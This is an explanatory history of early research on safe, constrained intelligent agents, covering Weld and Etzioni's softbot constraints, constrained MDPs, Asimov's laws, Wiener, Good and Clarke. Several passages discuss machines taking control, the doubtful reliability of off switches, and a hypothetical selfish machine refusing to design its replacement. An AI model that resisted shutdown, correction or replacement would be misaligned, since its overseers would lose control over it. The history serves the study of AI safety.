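# Early academic work on safe and constrained intelligent agents, before 2005

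## What it meant to make an agent safe

Between the 1940s and 2004, researchers published work on how to keep intelligent agents, machines that choose their own actions, within bounds set by people. No organised field of AI safety existed then. The ideas came from specialists in planning, formal verification, reinforcement learning and other areas, and from a few writers who looked ahead to machines more capable than any person.

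An *agent*, in this literature, is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to reach goals that people have given it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes a loop in which the agent receives some indication of the state of its environment and picks an action, which changes that state. A *softbot* (software robot) is an agent that acts through computer commands instead of a body. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an imaginary softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The loss of the files is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that was not part of its goal. At first, making such an agent safe meant ruling out the side effects that people could name beforehand.

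### Goals, constraints and penalties

For example, a cleaning robot in a store room might have to empty its full dust bin in the kitchen. A hall joins the two rooms, and a longer route runs through an office and a back corridor. Somebody has just mopped the hall, and the robot must not cross the wet floor.

The empty bin is the robot's goal, a condition that must be true when the robot finishes. The rule about the floor is a *hard constraint*, a condition the agent must not violate, whatever it would gain by doing so. A designer who wants a less absolute rule can instead set a penalty for crossing the wet floor, which the agent weighs against its rewards.

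Suppose a robot earns 10 points for going through the hall and 6 for taking the slower route through the office, with a penalty of 5 for crossing a wet floor. When the hall is wet, that route nets only 5 points, so the robot goes through the office. If the bin then becomes urgent and the designer doubles both rewards but not the penalty, the hall nets 15 points and the office 12, so the robot crosses the wet floor. The robot is working correctly, but the hall's advantage in reward has grown from 4 points to 8, which is more than the penalty. A hard constraint would rule out the wet crossing however large the reward.

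Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function, a more general tool that ranks the possible states of the world, but rejected it for computational reasons. An agent that has to find the best plan may, in the worst case, have to examine every plan, while an agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. They conceded that constraints express less than utilities do, which matters when an agent must choose between two bad outcomes. If the kitchen catches fire and the robot carries the extinguisher, most people would want it to cross the wet floor. A hard constraint would forbid this, but a well-chosen penalty would allow it. Weld and Etzioni left open whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods.

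What a constraint amounts to in practice depends on how the agent picks its actions, and early agents did this in quite different ways.

### A filter on plans

*Classical planning* means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, usually under assumptions that Weld and Etzioni list: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, it is the only cause of change, and each action is indivisible, with results the agent can predict exactly. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call this kind of foreknowledge an omniscience assumption. An agent that can predict the exact outcome of any plan gains nothing by observing the world as it acts, so it can choose the whole sequence in advance and carry it out without sensing.

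The cleaning robot's planner searches through sequences of moves. Write $s_0$ for the starting state and $s_j$ for the state after the $j$-th action of a plan with $n$ actions. The goal requires only that the bin be empty in the last state, $s_n$. The constraint is that the robot must not be in the hall while the hall is wet in any $s_j$. The plan "hall, kitchen, empty the bin" reaches the goal but breaks the constraint at $s_1$, so the planner rejects it. "Office, corridor, kitchen, empty the bin" passes at every step. If the hall were the only way to the kitchen, no plan would pass and the robot would have to refuse the job. Weld and Etzioni wanted this refusal from the constraints they called dont-disturb. Their weaker type, restore, has to hold only at the end of the plan.

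The filter is simple to state and easy to check, but it guarantees safety only in the planner's model of the building. If the cleaner starts mopping the back corridor after the robot has set off, the robot will keep following a plan that was safe when the planner made it, and nothing will prompt it to inspect the floor.

### A forbidden transition

Many agents, such as a robot that cleans a building all year, have no set end point and need a plan that responds to events for as long as they run. A *finite-state automaton* provides such a plan as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, gives several reasons for preferring automata to classical plans: they allow action sequences of unlimited length, their states can stand for subtasks, and a designer can write plans for several agents separately and then combine them. She acknowledges,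 however, that researchers had done much more work on generating classical plans automatically.

The cleaning robot's automaton might have the states SWEEPING, CROSSING and EMPTYING, with CROSSING as the only link between the other two. This example omits the office route to keep the drawing small. The constraint now forbids any transition into CROSSING while the hall is wet, so the designer adds the condition "floor dry" to both transitions into that state.

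That is not sufficient, because the robot can enter a dry hall and the cleaner can start mopping while the robot is still in it. *Model checking* finds such cases by automatically searching all reachable states of a system's model to test whether a stated property always holds. Here the model combines the robot's three states with the floor's two, which makes six combinations, and the property is that CROSSING never occurs with a wet floor. Suppose that the robot and cleaner take turns to act. The search starts from SWEEPING with a dry floor, moves to CROSSING with a dry floor, and then reaches CROSSING with a wet floor. The checker reports that the property fails and returns this path as a counterexample. If the designer adds a rule that the cleaner may not start while the robot is in the hall, a second search reaches only the five permitted combinations, so the property holds. The search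 always ends because the number of states is finite, but it may take a very long time. The combinations multiply with each agent, so ten agents with six states each make about 60 million. Gordon calls the basic method brute-force search and reports that special reduction techniques had extended it to a system of $10^{120}$ states. She also cites a case in which a model checker found an error that would have caused a control system for buildings to make earthquake vibrations worse.

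A designer could instead have the robot test the floor before each move. Gordon objects that such a run-time check does not ensure that the plan left after unsafe moves are blocked is a good one. A robot that stops at the door of a wet hall keeps the floor clean, but if the hall never dries, the robot waits there indefinitely with a full bin.

Gordon's agents change their automata as they learn, and she uses "side effects" to mean the unwanted changes in behaviour that learning can cause. This use is narrower than the general definition but fits it, because those changes are also unrequested.

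### A limit on expected cost

Unlike a classical plan or Gordon's automaton, a *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues use one to model an office robot whose attempts to move to the next room succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Instead of a sequence of actions, the agent has a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. Boutilier and colleagues point out that one can treat most AI planning problems as special cases of MDPs. The aim is a plan with high expected utility, whereas the classical planner sought one guaranteed to reach the goal.

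With a complete model, a computer can work out the best policy before the agent moves at all. The value of a state is the best expected sum of rewards obtainable from it, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \right)$$

One can start from arbitrary values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum.

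*Reinforcement learning* is used when nobody has the model. The agent learns which actions to take from rewards received by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method described by Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each state. After every trial, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of what comes next. The cleaning robot could learn this way from the original rewards, 5 points net for the wet hall and 6 for the office. If both estimates start at zero, each run is treated as a single decision, and the estimate moves halfway each time, the estimates after one run each way are 2.5 and 3. The robot now prefers the office, but it had to cross the wet floor to learn this. Worse, a robot that tried the hall first, and afterwards always took the way with the higher estimate, would never try the office.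 A learner therefore has to explore, and Kaelbling and colleagues warn that an algorithm that tries to reach optimal behaviour quickly may incur large penalties while it learns.

The obvious way to write the rule about the floor into an MDP is to add a penalty to the reward, but this has the weakness already described. The alternative is a constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller that must minimise one cost while keeping other costs below set limits, and lists delays, losses and throughput as typical objectives. In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises its expected return $J_r(\pi)$ over policies $\pi$, subject to an expected safety cost $J_c(\pi)$ of no more than $d$.

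Suppose each wet crossing has a cost of 1, the reward no longer includes the penalty, and the expected cost per run may be at most 0.1. If the robot takes the hall with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$, and its expected cost is $p$. The best permitted choice is $p = 0.1$, which gives an expected reward of 6.4. The optimal policy sends the robot across the wet floor by design on one run in ten, because the budget allows it.

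The usual method of solution brings the penalty back. One looks for the saddle point of

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\, \bigl( J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) \bigr),$$

in which $\lambda$ is a price per unit of safety cost. For the robot the price comes out at 4. Below that it would always take the hall, above it never, and at exactly 4 the two routes are worth the same. So a constrained MDP still trades safety against reward. The gain over an ordinary penalty is that the designer states an acceptable frequency of violations and the mathematics supplies the rate.

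Recent work treats the constrained MDP as standard and acknowledges this weakness. Using a maximum temperature as its example, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantees as merely statistical, because individual violations remain possible as long as the average over many episodes stays under the limit. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) reserves the term "hard constraint" for a test that every action must pass before the agent executes it. When he applied such a test to the actions chosen by a learned driving policy, with a fallback for any action that failed, the average collision rate over four simulated driving tasks fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069. He compared this with the same policy without any safety mechanism, so the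 result does not show how a learner trained under an expected-cost limit would have done. The guarantee also assumes an accurate estimate of each action's cost and an acceptable fallback in every state.

Setting the limit $d$ to zero would turn the expected-cost limit into a hard constraint, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they never occur. This can rule out all useful action when outcomes are partly random. If the robot's wheels slip and it goes through an open door into the hall on one office run in a hundred, no route has an expected cost of zero, and the only permitted policy is to stay in the store room. Among their ways to judge an agent, Boutilier and colleagues mention a compromise in which it reaches the goal with sufficient probability while avoiding disastrous states "with near certainty", though someone must still decide what probability counts as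 near certainty.

### Two strands, and the boundary at 2005

All of the early work described so far concerned agents that people were then building, or could have built. Weld and Etzioni say they adopted the familiar framework of classical planning because the robot brain of Asimov's stories was out of reach. Another strand concerned *superintelligent machines*, which would far surpass people in all intellectual work (the statistician I. J. Good called them "ultraintelligent"). Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, is a late example. He argues that people have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them but can design the motives of their machines, and he calls for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. Hibbard wanted to settle what the machine would pursue, whereas a wet-floor rule takes the goal for granted and restricts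 the means.

Weld and Etzioni's reference list ranges from planning algorithms and software safety to one of Asimov's stories, but includes nothing on superintelligent machines. One paper is thin evidence that the two strands ignored each other in general.

2005 is a convenient place to stop because organised meetings on the subject began about then. On 4–6 November 2005 AAAI, an American scientific society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, one of eight in its autumn series. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired it. The claim that it was the first international symposium on machine ethics comes from the organisers' side, in the author note to Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good*. AAAI published nineteen papers in the proceedings, including one on Asimov's laws and one on a mobile robot with utilitarian principles.

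Hibbard had submitted his paper to this meeting. He wrote in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that the organisers rejected it after what he considered poor reviewing, but invited him to show a poster. He complained that nearly all the papers on implementing machine ethics relied on logic, and that the symposium should at least have considered reinforcement learning.

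## Asimov, Wiener and Good on keeping machines under control, 1942 to 1982

Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, set out three laws of robotics in "Runaround", a short story published in March 1942. They became the best-known rules for intelligent machines, although Asimov wrote them to generate plots for his stories. Over the next forty years several scientists, chiefly Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, asked how people could stay in charge of machines that might outdo them. These scientists mostly described the problem, and only Asimov described a mechanism, though a fictional one, in enough detail for a reader to work out what it would do.

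### The three laws and "Runaround"

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the first two. Read literally, the laws are strictly ranked, so a robot must carry out even a trivial order that would destroy it, and must refuse any order, however urgent, that would injure someone.

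In "Runaround" two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the cells that shield their station from the sun, and they will die of heat without it. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. When Speedy fails to return, they find it running in a wide circle around the pool and reciting comic-opera lyrics. Powell works out that Donovan's order conflicts with the Third Law, because gas near the pool would corrode the robot's body. Donovan gave the order without stressing its importance, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model. The Third Law therefore drives Speedy back as it nears the pool, until the danger fades enough for the order to send it forward again.

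Asimov gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces the behaviour. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength of 5, and the danger pushes it away with strength $8-d$ at a distance of $d$ miles. The two balance at 3 miles, because the push is stronger closer in and weaker further out. They balance equally at every point on the 3-mile circle, so nothing stops the robot from running around it. An order of strength 9 would exceed the push even at the edge of the pool, and the robot would fetch the selenium.

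The engineers first try to increase the danger with an acid that releases more of the harmful gas in the heat. Speedy backs away and settles into a new balance further out, as the formula predicts if the 8 becomes a 10. Then Powell walks out into the sunlight until the heat threatens his life. Because the First Law outweighs everything else, Speedy breaks off to rescue him. Afterwards the engineers send Speedy to a different pool, with an order that makes its importance clear.

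None of this could have happened under a literal ranking of the laws, because the Second Law stands above the Third and even a weak order should have beaten a strong instinct for survival. Speedy's brain evidently weighs the laws, like the penalty for crossing a wet floor, instead of applying them as hard constraints, so its behaviour depends on the weights. The manufacturer had a sensible reason for this, since a strict ranking would let anyone destroy an expensive machine with a careless remark. But whoever tunes the weights has to foresee every combination of order and danger, and the manufacturer had not foreseen this one.

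Asimov's robot stories depend on such failures for their plots. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they hope to hear, since hurt feelings count as harm. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, also includes Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines directed to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. These machines follow their directive, but it leads to abuse because the word "harm" is so broad. Stories like these supply cases for testing a rule, though they prove nothing about real robots. Roger Clarke used Asimov's stories for this purpose half a century later.

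### Turing's expectation

In his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the British mathematician Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. He thought the machines would probably soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He cited *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Samuel Butler had imagined machines overtaking their makers.

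*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing says people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentions this only to say that even then the species would feel "greatly humbled", and he does not examine whether the switch would work. Unlike Butler, who in 1863 had proposed destroying every machine, Turing offered a prediction and a source of anxiety but defended no means of control.

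### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected a belief he had met among the public, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and the inference people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

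Wiener argued that people might criticise a machine's actions too late to be of use, even if they could in principle come to understand every element of its behaviour, because understanding it might take them far longer than the machine needs to act. This can happen with a machine that is faster than a person but no cleverer. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to what he sees.

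His main evidence was IBM's program for playing checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained or mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A learning machine also stops from time to time to search the record of past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Suppose a piece has weight 3 and mobility has weight 1. A move that wins a piece but loses two points of mobility scores 1, while a quiet move that gains two points of mobility scores 2, so the machine plays the quiet move. If the machine then raises the weight of a piece to 5 based on the record, without anyone choosing that value, the capture scores 3 and the machine plays it instead. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training such machines could clearly beat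 the person who had programmed them, and he took this to mean that they had escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". That is a strong phrase for a program that could only play checkers and, as Wiener noted, was still clumsy in the endgame. But the result does support his narrower claim that designers lose sight of how such a machine reaches its decisions.

Wiener then turned to correction. Human action depends on feedback, and he compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense their position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because he learns only from a mountain of unsaleable bottles that he should have stopped production six months earlier.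 If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell, it has about 1.8 million unsold bottles after six months. A switch that took an hour to work instead of a second would have added only about 400, so nearly all of the loss comes from the delay in noticing.

The bottles also differ from the deleted files in Weld and Etzioni's example, which were a side effect. The owner asked for bottles and got them in a quantity he did not want, and a rule that protected everything else in the factory would not have prevented this. Wiener thought the same error could arise in a machine that learned to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won on points and sacrificed the nation. He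 also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

Wiener's conclusion joins the two arguments. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interference is easy to overlook, but a mistaken purpose does limited damage if somebody can notice and stop the machine in time. Slow correction, in turn, matters less if the purpose is right. The danger Wiener described needs both faults, so a designer could in theory address it by fixing either one.

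Wiener did not explain how to do either. He asked that understanding of machines develop in step with their performance, but left the method open. He was also pessimistic about demanding obedience, because a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely subservient, and Wiener held that the two do not go together. The article offers no solution, but it states the problem precisely enough that a later reader could tell whether a proposed solution addressed it.

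### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Newspapers had been presenting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. This may explain why Samuel aimed at the idea of machines with desires of their own. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions a machine seems to show belong to the programmer, he says in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, because the programmer specified either the intentions in advance or the rules by which the machine derives subsidiary ones. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

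Samuel's argument is defensible as an account of the checkers program. The programmer chose the factors, the aim of winning and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and everything else followed from those. But Wiener's warning did not depend on the machine having a will. His bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out the only intention he gave it. If Samuel is right that a machine only carries out specified intentions, then nothing in the machine will stop it from acting on a mistaken specification. His distinction between specified and subsidiary intentions does little to answer this, because a result can follow strictly from the programmer's rules even if the programmer did not foresee it and would have forbidden it. Samuel's point about will also does not address Wiener's concern about speed.

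Samuel's argument counts against Butler's picture of ruling machines and against Wiener's passage on slavery, which suggests a mind with wishes of its own. Samuel was also right to insist on human responsibility, but he did not answer the central argument about purpose.

Samuel (1962) kept to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, describing the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified", since computers had contributed so much to progress. Yet in the same comments he approved of Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger of the machine lay not in any independent will but in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a description that fits Wiener's bottle factory. The two men seem to have agreed on the source of the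 danger but not on its size. Twenty years of useful computers were some evidence for Samuel's view, but he also noted that the automatic factory was still not fully realised, so nobody had yet tested Wiener's example.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, agreed with Wiener about what machines could originate. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the saying "a computer will do only what it is programmed to do" was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems. He cited a machine's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle $AOB$ are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image instead of drawing an extra line. Since $OA = OB$, $OB = OA$ and the angle at $O$ is common, $AOB$ and $BOA$ are congruent.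 Good said that some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of. He suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

Good's own contribution, first put forward in a June 1959 report for IBM, concerned machines that design machines. In the passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that a good enough machine can design a better one, an "explosion" follows, and the machines take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, had come close to the idea ten years earlier. He argued that automata below a certain complexity can build only simpler automata,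 while each one above it can build something more complex than itself.

In the 1962 paper, Good described a route to more intelligent machines. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He guessed that many times that expense would then buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and that spending a small percentage more would buy that of the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

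Good named and defined the ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

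The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the successor will be or how quickly it will arrive. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor twice as capable, and each successor does the same in half the time. The total design time is then $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$ years, which never exceeds 2, while capability grows without limit. If each improvement is instead half the size of the one before, capability runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but none reaches a capability of 2. The argument therefore depends on whether improvements get harder faster than the designers get better, which Good's premises leave open. He had conceded in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

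### Docility, motivation and ethics

Samuel had denied that machines have a will, but Good did not think they needed one. In 1962 he replied to the objection that a thing without pleasure or pain cannot be motivated. A homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, he wrote, and machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. He expected "properly 'motivated'" machines to give useful political and economic advice. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but he thought people could get around this by letting it improve itself instead. He wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he wrote, the two would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. That prediction is hard to reconcile with United Nations control, because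 the machines would be making the decision.

In the same paper, Good proposed training a machine like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, and asked under what circumstances a machine should reinforce itself. This is close to a mechanism for giving machines the aim of serving people, but Good offered it as a way to make them intelligent and did not develop it for that purpose.

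In 1965 Good reduced the safeguard to a proviso. He wrote that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point. As a method of control, the proviso is circular. People would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could rely on its advice only if it were already docile, which is most of what they wanted to achieve. They would also have to judge advice from something far more intelligent than themselves, which is where Wiener expected human understanding to fall behind. Gizmodo notes that quotations of this passage often leave out the proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Leaving out the proviso makes Good's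 sentence read as a promise, and leaving out both passages hides that he was urging people to hurry to build a machine whose safety he had left conditional.

In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so large that it was not too early to consider it. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Good doubted that people could rely on an off switch against a machine more intelligent than they were, and concluded that they had to watch its motivation, as they should with politicians. He did not propose a safeguard for the association to adopt, or a test for determining a machine's motives.

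Caring about motivation raises the question of which motives are right. In 1982, again in the timeline's quotation, Good observed that philosophers had not come near to solving their problems in 2,500 years. He asked whether people had to solve them before designing an adequate ethical machine, and said they could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This changes the order of work he had recommended in 1959, when the important thing was to give the machines the right aim. The machine would still need a provisional aim while it worked on the philosophical problems, and that aim would have to be good enough to make it answer honestly and accept correction. Nobody had specified such an aim by 1993, when Vernor Vinge took up the intelligence explosion again.

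## Two answers to Asimov in computer science, 1993 and 1994

Good's proposals concerned a hypothetical machine, but by the early 1990s computer scientists had a more immediate problem, because programs that chose their own actions already had access to people's files. Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, examined Asimov's robot stories to see whether similar rules could control real machines, and concluded that no set of rules would do so reliably. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, of the University of Washington, thought rules could work if they were narrow enough for a planning program to check.

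### Clarke on the gaps in the laws

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article in *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment on a design. Many of the failures he collected come from the words of the laws. In one story, an engineer tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins an experiment. Whoever programs the definition of "human" can also narrow it, and the robot may then injure anyone the definition excludes without breaking the First Law.

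Even if the laws were clearly worded, a robot would still have to make judgements. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, a small injury that a strict reading of the laws would forbid. The laws give no way to weigh a likely small harm to one person against an unlikely grave harm to another. They can also deadlock, for example when two people in equal danger need the same robot. Clarke thought a robot should recognise such cases and choose arbitrarily. Robots can also cause harm through ignorance, as when one adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it, and neither knows that it has helped to poison someone. Clarke also noticed that an intruder might disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait.

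Clarke then wrote out the extra laws that the stories tacitly rely on. His Meta-Law allows a robot to act only if its actions are subject to the laws, and his Procreation Law forbids it to help make a robot that is exempt from them. Others require robots to obey and protect the robots ranked above them, and to do the work they were programmed to do. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, reprint the full set and list problems that Clarke left open, such as liability and the handling of complaints. Clarke meant the longer list as a warning, because every addition brought new terms to interpret. He expected that a real attempt to write such laws would produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

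Clarke's conclusion that rules cannot reliably constrain robots goes further than his evidence. Asimov's stories can expose a gap in one set of rules, but he chose his cases for the trouble they caused, and they cannot show that every set has a gap. Clarke's advice to designers does not depend on that conclusion. He wanted them to use the laws of robotics as guidelines for their own work, from first design to maintenance, and to leave people in charge of decisions that no known procedure settles. He also asked for regular checks that the safeguards still worked, and for legislation that set out in advance who would be responsible for any harm.

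### A softbot that could do damage

Weld and Etzioni's concerns applied to a working program, their Internet Softbot. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how it could send mail, transfer files and run other commands on a UNIX computer. A user stated a goal, such as sending the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, and the softbot worked out how to reach it. It would look up every Mitchell there, ask the user to choose if there were several, and then find an address and a suitable file format.

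They saw the greatest danger in this ability to plan. Their planner was sound, meaning any plan it produced would reach the goal if its assumptions held. But many plans can reach the same goal with different side effects, and soundness does not favor harmless ones. Their example was the softbot that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. In their AAAI conference paper, Weld and Etzioni added a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

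The subtitle of that paper was "a call to arms", and its main purpose was to get other researchers to work on the problem. Weld and Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. They posed four questions:

1. How should one formalise the rich but informal notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
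3. How should it resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
4. When should it prevent a person from harming herself?

They gave technical answers to the first three within classical planning, but only sketched an answer to the fourth and listed reasons to doubt it.

Before presenting their own method, Weld and Etzioni rejected utility functions for the computational reasons already described. They also considered a general temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at which times. The agent could then be required to prove that each action was harmless before executing it. They called this approach elegant but computationally intractable, and found the existing planners that accepted goals about periods of time too inefficient for their needs.

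They also considered reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings instead of planning ahead. A designer could make such an agent safe by carefully engineering how it interacts with its environment, but would have to repeat this work for every goal the agent might pursue and every user with a different idea of harm. That might be acceptable for a machine with one job and one owner, but the softbot was supposed to take arbitrary goals from many people.

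Their own solution was to restrict what a user could tell the agent about harm. They compared this to earlier work on knowledge representation, in which researchers had made automatic reasoning faster by limiting the language used to state facts.

### Dont-disturb and restore

A dont-disturb constraint takes a logical sentence $C$, which may contain variables. For instance, $C$ might be $\mathit{protected}(f)$, meaning that other people cannot read file $f$. A substitution $\theta$ replaces the variables with particular objects, so that $C\theta$ might be $\mathit{protected}(\text{letter.txt})$. Write $W_0$ for the description of the world at the start and $W_j$ for its description after the $j$-th of the plan's $n$ actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

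$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta,$$

where $\models$ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. In words, whatever instances of $C$ are true when the agent starts must still be true after each action. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it guarantees to respect all its dont-disturb constraints.

The condition on $W_0$ makes this weaker than an order to keep $C$ true, because the agent is responsible only for violations that it adds. In their example, the constraint covers all of Gore's files, but one of them is already readable when the agent starts. The agent must not expose any more files, but it does not have to protect the one already exposed.

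This solves a problem with lists of rules. Two constraints that require conditions to hold over periods of time may contradict each other, and no algorithm can detect the contradiction in every case. Dont-disturb constraints can never conflict in this way, because an agent that does nothing adds no violations, so the empty plan satisfies any list of them.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate the point with the constraint dont-disturb($P(x) \wedge \neg P(x)$), which they read as an order not to change the truth of $P$ for any object. Under a literal application of their definition, however, the constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. To keep $P$ unchanged, a user would need two constraints, dont-disturb($P(x)$) and dont-disturb($\neg P(x)$). The mistake does not affect the claim about consistency, but it shows that even the inventors of a constraint language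 could easily misjudge what one of its constraints meant.

Sometimes dont-disturb is too strong. A softbot that has to search compressed mail files must uncompress them first, and the user will not mind as long as they end up compressed again. For this Weld and Etzioni defined restore($C$), which applies only to the final state $W_n$ and takes account of the goal $G$. A plan satisfies it if, for every $\theta$,

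$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta\bigr).$$

They call an agent "tidy" if it respects all its restore constraints. The second alternative covers a user who asks for something the constraint would undo. If the goal is to have thesis.tex uncompressed, the agent should not compress it again.

Under these definitions, dont-disturb takes strict priority over the goal, and the goal takes strict priority over restore. If the only way to carry out an order would break a dont-disturb constraint, the agent must refuse, just as Asimov's First Law overrides obedience. If the only way would leave a file uncompressed, the agent should go ahead, because Weld and Etzioni thought a direct order should outweigh a standing wish for tidiness. The formal definition of restore is slightly stricter. It excuses a mess that the goal logically entails,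 but not one the agent makes because it has no clean method. In the second case the agent still obeys, but its plan does not count as tidy.

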